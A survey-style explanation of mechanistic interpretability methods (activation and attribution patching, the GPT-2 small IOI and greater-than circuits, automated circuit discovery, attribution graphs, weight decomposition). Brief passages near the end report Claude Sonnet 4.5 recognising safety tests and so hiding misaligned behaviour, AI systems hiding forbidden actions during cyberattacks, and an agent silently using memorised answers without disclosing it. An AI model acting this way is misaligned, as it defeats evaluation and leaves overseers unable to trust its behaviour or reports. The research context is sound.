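McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top token's logit through the unembedding. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers' outputs change in response.

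For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation may also disrupt later layers, which would be expected to make the total effect at least as large. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

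One earlier hypothesis was that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla was trained without it and still compensates.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text in several models, including GPT-2 small. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

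Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which doesn't respond to the missing information at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream. If the normalisation factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. With a logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.3-0.51=-0.21$. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

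Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The normalisation factor fell on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 98.75% after mean ablation and on 90.66% after resampling. They recommend either holding the normalisation factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

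Self-repair rarely hides a very important head completely, because even 30% of a large effect is easy to see. It is more of a problem for moderately important heads and in narrow tasks where the repair may be complete. Ablating a head together with its suspected backups can reveal what each would do alone.

### Patches that work through dormant directions

Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, because the whole activation contains much unrelated information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

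A two-coordinate activation shows how. The first coordinate is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate affects the answer strongly, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The clean activation is then $s=(1,0)$ and the corrupted one is $b=(-1,0)$. Patching along the diagonal direction $v=(0.71, 0.71)$ gives

$$b + \big((s-b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1).$$

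The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer changes. Replacing the whole activation with $(1,0)$ would not change the answer, because the second coordinate would stay at 0. A researcher who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model stores the name along $v$.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. The risk is greatest with methods such as distributed alignment search, which look for the direction that changes the output most effectively.

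Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad because it would also class some sensible explanations as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect its output. Almost any direction learned from data will lie partly in those dimensions, and this alone doesn't make it misleading, so the definition needs to be used with care.

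It is more important to check whether the part that affects the output also varies with the name on ordinary prompts. In the example it doesn't. Patching the whole activation is a quick first check. If this has a much weaker effect than the one-direction patch, that is a warning sign.

### Estimating many patches at once

GPT-2 small has 516,096 neuron activations on the 14-token prompt, and patching them separately would take one run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which calculates slopes as in training.

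Let $M(a)$ be the output score when an activation is $a$, and let $a+\delta$ be its value on the other prompt. The exact effect of the patch is $\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. For a small change, $M$ is nearly a straight line, so the effect is approximately its slope times the change:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta = \sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\,\delta_i.$$

One backward pass gives the slope for every activation in the model. The estimate fails when the slope changes a lot between $a$ and $a+\delta$. Suppose $M$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ and the patch moves $a$ from −6 to 6. The score rises by 0.995, but the curve is almost flat at −6, so the estimate is only 0.03.

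Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, this raises the estimate to 0.21, which is still poor. Splitting the change into five equal steps and applying the correction at each gives 0.99.

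The curvature comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, not from the patched component itself. Curvature at the component had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (0.04), and using the component's curvature to correct the estimates made them worse. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of effects.

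| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, repeated names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 small, choosing a later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, repeated names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The errors can change which components look important. On the names task in GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th. The table also shows that a single step made the estimates less accurate in Pythia, and five steps hardly helped with facts in Gemma.

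Zhang and Wang suggest using the size of the correction relative to the estimate as a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Even a perfect estimate would depend on the choice of prompt and metric, just as an exact patch does. For a short list of promising components, running the exact patches is the simplest check.

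## Circuits: tracing a whole behaviour through GPT-2

Patching shows which parts of GPT-2 small matter for a prompt, but not how those parts together produce the answer "Mary". A circuit analysis also requires working out what each part does and which other parts use its output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for prompts like the one about Mary and John. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer is the person who receives the drink.

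The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% on the same task. A difference in scoring may explain the gap, since the right name can score higher than the repeated name and still rank below a word such as "the".

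### How GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary"

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. The table's third column lists the row each head adds its output to, and the fourth lists the row it takes information from.

| Type of head | Number | Writes to | Attends to | Role |
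|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Record that the token before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 2 strong, 1 weaker | second "John" | first "John" | Record that this name occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 2 strong, 2 weaker | second "John" | "went" | Record the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
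| Name mover | 3 | last "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last "to" | varies | Take over if the name movers fail |

By the middle layers, the row for the second "John" contains the information that the name is a repeat. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here John) copy this information into the last row. The name movers compute their queries from that row, so the information changes which words they attend to. They give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copy that name into the prediction.

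The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the repeated name itself and one for the position where it first occurred. The position signal matters more. When Wang and colleagues altered only the positions recorded by the duplicate-token and induction heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads' output directly. Altering only the names caused less than 8% of that drop. GPT-2 small therefore identifies the name to avoid mainly by its position, such as fourth place.

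Negative name movers are harder to explain, because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

### Working backwards from the answer

The team found these heads by working backwards from the logits. At each step, they used path patching to replace one head's output along a chosen path with its output on a prompt that had three unrelated names. Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

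1. Patching the direct paths to the logits identified the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which lowered the logit difference when patched, and the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), which raised it.
2. Patching the paths to the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads.
3. Patching the paths to the values that the S-inhibition heads copy identified two duplicate-token and two induction heads.
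4. Patching the paths to the keys that the induction heads match at "went" identified the previous-token heads.

Path patching shows that a head affects a particular later head, but not what the earlier head does. To test whether name movers really copy names, Wang and colleagues took the row for a name after the first MLP, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and applied the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that name movers copy names in general. The evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads is weaker, and the team lists checks on those heads that it had no time to do.

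The team found the backup heads by ablating all three name movers at once, which lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with that head's average output on prompts with three different names. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference for the full model and $F(C)$ the average for the circuit alone. Faithfulness requires a small gap between them:

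$$|F(M)-F(C)| = 0.46.$$

The circuit therefore reached about 3.10 of the full 3.56, or 87%.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of a mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either one is enough. A circuit with only one of them would score perfectly. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when a researcher removes the same set of heads $K$ from both:

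$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K\subseteq C.$$

In the two-route example, removing the known route leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model still answers correctly.

The IOI circuit passed this test when the team removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type. But when they searched for the sets on which it would do worst, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Those sets mixed several types of head and had no obvious interpretation, so the circuit must omit something important.

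Minimality requires that every head matters in some context. For each head $v$, the team looked for a set $K$ whose removal made $v$ important:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|.$$

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full one, but removing heads at random quickly showed that it was incomplete.

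The scores also leave out the MLPs, which the team never ablated in these tests. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones destroyed the behaviour. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar, so they still contained the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but it explains much less about why GPT-2 predicts a name at all.

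### Later years: a circuit built on MLPs

MLPs perform most of the computation in a second well-known circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small gives endings above 32 a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than that of endings from 00 to 32.

Several heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to "32" and copy it to the last row. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 then raise the logits of later years, and MLP 8 mostly contributes through them. When Hanna and colleagues gave the rest of the model a prompt with the start year 1701, this circuit kept about 89% of the original probability difference. When they instead gave the 1701 prompt only to the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6 points.

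No single neuron can compute "greater than", because the cutoff between wrong and right end years has to move with the start year. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it favours the same end years whether the war began in 1732 or 1780, and only the strength of the effect changes. Summing the outputs of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 gives a rough version of the moving cutoff.

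Hanna and colleagues also plotted the activations that enter these MLPs and found the start years arranged in order. However, there is little evidence that GPT-2 needs this ordering to compare numbers. Removing the directions in the plot had little effect, and removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs only lowered the difference from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

The circuit also accounts for some of GPT-2's mistakes. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit and wrongly favours years after 32. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, GPT-2 uses other components and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general understanding of numbers.

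### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding each of these circuits took a team many hand-designed experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose edges connect each component to the later components that use its output. It starts at the logits and works backwards, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge.

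For the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in that circuit. But ACDC is slow because it tests edges one at a time, and it handles redundant edges badly. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps only the other.

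Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate tests with estimates from slopes. If $u$ is a component's output on the clean prompt and $u'$ its output on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of corrupting its connection to a later component $v$ is

$$\hat\Delta_{u\to v} = (u'-u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial(\text{input of }v)},$$

where $M$ is the output score. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimates. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that EAP recovered hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC did, despite being much faster.

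Like attribution patching, EAP uses the slope at a single point. A version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slopes at several points between the clean and the corrupted input. For the S-shaped function in the earlier example, the single slope gave an estimate of 0.03, while the true effect is 0.995. Averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps gives 1.00.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced EAP-IG and compared it with EAP on tasks with known circuits. Both methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with the published ones, but the EAP circuits were less faithful. Overlap with a published circuit is a poor measure of success because a circuit missing only a few crucial edges can be unfaithful.

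The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, therefore scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour at a range of sizes. It covers four tasks, including IOI, and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best. A separate part of MIB tests whether methods can find the activations that hold a particular variable. The supervised method DAS did best on this part, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain coordinates, much as in the test on countries and continents in GPT-2 small.

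### What a faithfulness score depends on

Averaging over prompts can make a circuit look more faithful than it is. If GPT-2's logit difference were 3.56 on every prompt, a circuit that gave 6 on half the prompts and 1.12 on the rest would have the same average, so the gap would be zero even though the circuit was wrong on every prompt.

The choice of replacement values also matters. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averages over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that some name was a duplicate, and heads outside the circuit could have kept supplying it. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names.

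Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied such choices systematically in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They changed the replacement values and whether they removed whole components or single edges, and published circuits received very different scores. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. A score of 87% means little unless researchers report how they switched off the rest of the model, and two circuits' scores are comparable only if the same procedure produced both.

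Circuits can also change with the data used to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated EAP-IG as a statistical estimator and found that the selected edges varied considerably with the sample of prompts and the method's settings. One precaution is to repeat the search on new samples and report how often each edge appears.

A circuit's overall algorithm seems more stable than the individual components that implement it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. The algorithm stayed much the same, even though some heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over. An explanation of the roles that heads play may therefore hold for several models, although a list of specific heads, such as 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, applies to only one.

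As a harder test, Wang and colleagues tried a new kind of prompt. They predicted that GPT-2 would make more mistakes if both names occurred twice, so they added a sentence repeating the recipient's name, such as one about Mary enjoying the day, between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. In a control where the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

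This only partly supports the account. If GPT-2 followed the three-step rule literally, it would discard both names, choose between them at random and be wrong half the time, but it is wrong only a quarter of the time. Nainani and colleagues examined such variants in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and found that GPT-2 reuses the same heads, with some extra connections between them, so the account had identified the right heads but summarised them with too simple a rule.

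### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of heads and MLPs doesn't show what information passes between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues addressed this in *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, March 2025) by tracing features instead of components. Their method explains the model's behaviour on one prompt at a time.

The first step is to train a replacement for the model's MLPs. It is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

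$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to \ell}\, z^{k}.$$

Here $z^k$ holds the features that read their input at layer $k$, and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. A feature that ordinary transcoders would have to relearn at every layer can then appear only once.

For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their actual values and add an error term at each layer and position to correct for the transcoder's mistakes. The features then affect one another linearly, so each connection has a definite strength, and removing the weak ones leaves a graph small enough to read. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Swapping the Texas features for those of another state changed the answer to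 that state's capital.

The error terms ensure the graph reproduces the model's output, even where the transcoder explains very little. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Holding attention fixed is a serious limitation for a task like IOI. Such a graph could show that information about "Mary" travels from the second row to the last, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Most of Wang and colleagues' circuit explains the latter. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to trace how features produce attention scores.

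The graphs also depend on the labels people give to features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026) describe two features that respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. That second feature feeds into features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

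They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the model's answer. Using the usual evidence (top-activating examples and promoted tokens), it scored 0.446, where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5. This evidence is therefore hardly better than guessing for this purpose, at least when the candidates look alike. Adding a list of the later features that each candidate feeds into improved the score to 0.355.

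### Agents that explain circuits

AI agents can now run many of these experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention maps, and write its own prompts. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

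The agent did fairly well, making about 14 tool calls per component. But a simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered at once, did about equally well. This was strange if designing good experiments matters, so the team examined the test itself.

The published answers can be wrong. Earlier work labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's answer differed. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so the agent may have been penalised for a better answer.

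Claude's memory of published work is a more serious problem. It could list the heads in the IOI circuit by layer and number and describe their roles without running any experiments. It didn't mention this knowledge during the analysis, and it mostly avoided the published terminology, so nobody reading its reports would have noticed. For other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

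Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones to find out how much the systems relied on memory. Accuracy fell sharply once scrambled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so the systems weren't relying on memory alone. Below that level accuracy barely fell, either because the real pattern was still detectable or because Claude could answer from memory.

They also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it writes, and used the resulting changes in predictions as a measure of distance between heads. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it put similar heads together. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random groupings averaged −0.28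 and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, while the published grouping scored 0.21.

This test is harder to pass from memory alone, but it measures only the grouping. An agent could group the three name movers together, describe them as verb detectors, and get the same score. Asking an agent to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts, or after a new ablation, would test the description too.

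### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Circuit research began with the hope of eventually reverse-engineering whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from this goal over the previous year. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already been useful.

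Their main example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Subtracting a steering vector for test recognition raised the rate to about 8%. This did not require finding a circuit, and Nanda (2025) stresses in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the simple method worked better than more complex ones.

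The DeepMind team also thinks it measured progress badly. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their reconstruction scores without learning whether the features were useful. It learned far more from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and a clear link to a safety goal. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed.

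Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change a year later (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studies of model cognition at other levels of detail.

The reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what they write. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions. Lindsey presents this as a change in what the team needs to do now, not as a claim that complete explanations are impossible.

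The most direct reason to continue is that the goal may be closer than it looked. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are legible, researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first training a second model to untangle them, and agents could run the experiments at a scale no human team could manage. That would remove one of the main obstacles, but researchers would still have to explain how the neurons combine.

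Others object to how the DeepMind team chooses its projects. One commenter on the post argued that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what theirs would lead to. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, so if researchers compare both on the same practical task, they will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything.

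That complaint has some merit, because a steering vector can pass a practical test without anyone knowing why it works. But research on mechanisms can have measurable tests too. In the tests with doubled names and reversed years, researchers used circuits in GPT-2 small to predict or explain errors on prompts outside the original task.

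## Evidence from the weights alone

Circuits found by patching describe GPT-2 small on the prompts that researchers chose. The weights are the same for every prompt, so an explanation based on them could also cover inputs nobody has tried. But most weights connect coordinates that mean little by themselves. Multiplying weight matrices together helps, because some of the products connect tokens to tokens.

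### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are 768 by 64, and $W_O$ is 64 by 768. Elhage and colleagues showed that they matter only in pairs. Leaving out the biases, the attention score from row $i$ to row $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\,x_i\,(W_QW_K^\top)\,x_j^\top.$$

The product $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top$ determines which positions a head attends to, and $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$, from the earlier formula for a head's output, determines what it copies from them. Both matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, so a head can use only a small part of the residual stream. Queries and keys have no fixed meaning separately, since doubling every query and halving every key, for instance, leaves all the attention scores unchanged.

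Multiplying these products by the embedding matrix $E$ on both sides gives tables with a row and a column for every token. An entry of $E\,W_{QK}E^\top$ measures how strongly one token attends to another, and an entry of $E\,W_{OV}E^\top$ measures how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. For GPT-2 small, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, these tables describe everything the heads do, including their errors. Suppose a head makes "in" and "at" attend to an earlier "keep", and attending to "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay". The head then helps predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it copies doesn't depend on which token is attending. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights.

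Nobody can read billions of entries, so they summarised each copying table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. The summary can fail for individual tokens, however. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-3\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit.

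### How two heads make an induction head

An induction head continues "A B … A" with "B". In the "Mr Dursley" example, an earlier head adds information about "D" to the row for "urs", and the induction head uses it to find that row at the second "D". This match comes from one term of the attention score,

$$x_i\;W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\!\top}x_{j-1}^\top,$$

where (1) marks the earlier head and (2) the induction head. If the account is right, the matrix in the middle should match tokens with themselves, and the induction head's own $W_{OV}$ should copy. Elhage and colleagues found strongly positive eigenvalues for both in every induction head of a two-layer model. They had picked out these heads partly because the product in the middle was large, but a large product needn't have positive eigenvalues, so this test could have failed. The heads also worked on repeated sequences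 of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help.

A correction to "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" revised its diagram of which heads feed into which, because a software error had hidden some connections. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. GPT-2 could perform induction another way, because its position vectors are in the residual stream. When a token A appears a second time, one head could find the earlier A and pass on its position, and a later head could attend to the token after it. Two heads that behave alike may therefore have quite different weights.

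Anthropic researchers followed this up in 2022 by tracking language models of many sizes through training. Induction heads formed during a short period early on, and over the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. One-layer models, which can't combine heads across layers, showed no such jump unless the researchers changed the architecture so that keys could include the previous token. In small models, ablating the induction heads removed much of the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

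Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends less on induction heads than on attention heads that represent the task being demonstrated, especially in larger models. Many of these heads were induction heads earlier in training.

### Translating weights into words

Dar and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to every layer, projecting the attention and MLP weights of models such as GPT-2 medium into vocabulary space. Researchers also do this with the output vectors of single neurons. The calculation requires no input text, but it leaves out three things that affect what the weights do.

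The first problem is that representations change between layers. The token tables are computed as if a head in layer 9 received something like the original embeddings, but earlier blocks have rewritten the rows by then. The logit lens has the same problem. Wang and colleagues' copying test for name movers reduced the problem by starting from rows after the first MLP.

Normalisation is also missing, so a weight product doesn't give the size of an effect on a particular prompt.

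GELU makes the effect of one input to a neuron depend on its other inputs. Suppose two features each add 1 to a neuron's input and its bias is −1.5. Either feature alone gives an input of −0.5, which leaves the neuron nearly inactive, but together they give 0.5, which activates it. The vocabulary list for its input weights would show both features, but not that the neuron needs both to activate.

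Even exact calculations can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studied a one-layer transformer without normalisation. It replaced the MLP with a transcoder, added an error term to keep the model's output exact, and multiplied the weights together to calculate every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections.

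The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection could only make predictions worse. The likely cause is superposition. All these connections have to pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so useful ones create accidental ones.

Even in this tiny model, the weights alone didn't show which connections mattered. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text did promote Chinese characters, but helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Ranking connections by their measured effect on the output worked much better than ranking them by size, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01. Measuring those effects took about 537 million tokens of text.

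### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find better units than single weights, neurons or heads. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. With activations as columns,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each piece reads the input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The aim is that any one input should need only a few of them.

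Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in early 2025 with a method called APD, and Bushnaq and colleagues followed with a more scalable version, SPD. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a third version, VPD, to a full language model. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then replaces the weights with

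$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top, \qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1,$$

and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A necessary piece has to stay, while an unnecessary one can be weakened by any amount, in any combination with others.

Removing all the unnecessary pieces at once would be a weaker test. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Removing only one changes the logit by 5. VPD therefore sets some of the multipliers at random and others to do as much damage as possible.

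The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, with a residual stream as wide as GPT-2 small's. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces in the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and the model needed 205 of them for a typical token. The original model's loss was 2.71. Keeping only the pieces marked as necessary raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The pieces therefore capture much of the model's behaviour but miss a good deal of it.

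The decomposition also broke down when the multipliers were optimised for long enough to do the most damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, so it's unclear how much is enough. They also found that the pieces of attention layers usually span several heads, so factorising each head separately, as above, can split a single mechanism into parts.

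Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. Their method, ASPD, ties each piece of a matrix to a sparse feature of the activations. A piece is switched on when its feature is active, and together the pieces must reproduce the matrix's output. In the circuit for the Mary and John task, deleting one pair of pieces from an S-inhibition head's query and key weights largely suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. A piece in an induction head was less specific, responding to any token after a name rather than only to the token after "John".

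ASPD was also compared with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. In the intruder test, a judge model tried to pick the one text out of five that didn't belong to a piece, so random guessing would score 0.20 on average. The editing test removed pieces linked to a chosen feature and measured how well the effect was confined to that feature, compared with removing random pieces.

| Model | Intruder test, ASPD | Intruder test, VPD | Editing, ASPD | Editing, VPD |
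|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

The intruder test gives ASPD an advantage, because the sparse features that switch its pieces on were trained much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and such features tend to be easy to label. The editing results are better evidence about the weights. But Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination, so their pieces have passed a less demanding test of faithfulness. None of these studies decomposed a whole model larger than GPT-2 small, and the work on Qwen3-8B covers a single matrix.

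### Training models with few weights

Researchers can train a model to have weights that are easier to interpret, rather than analyzing a finished model. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections to trace.

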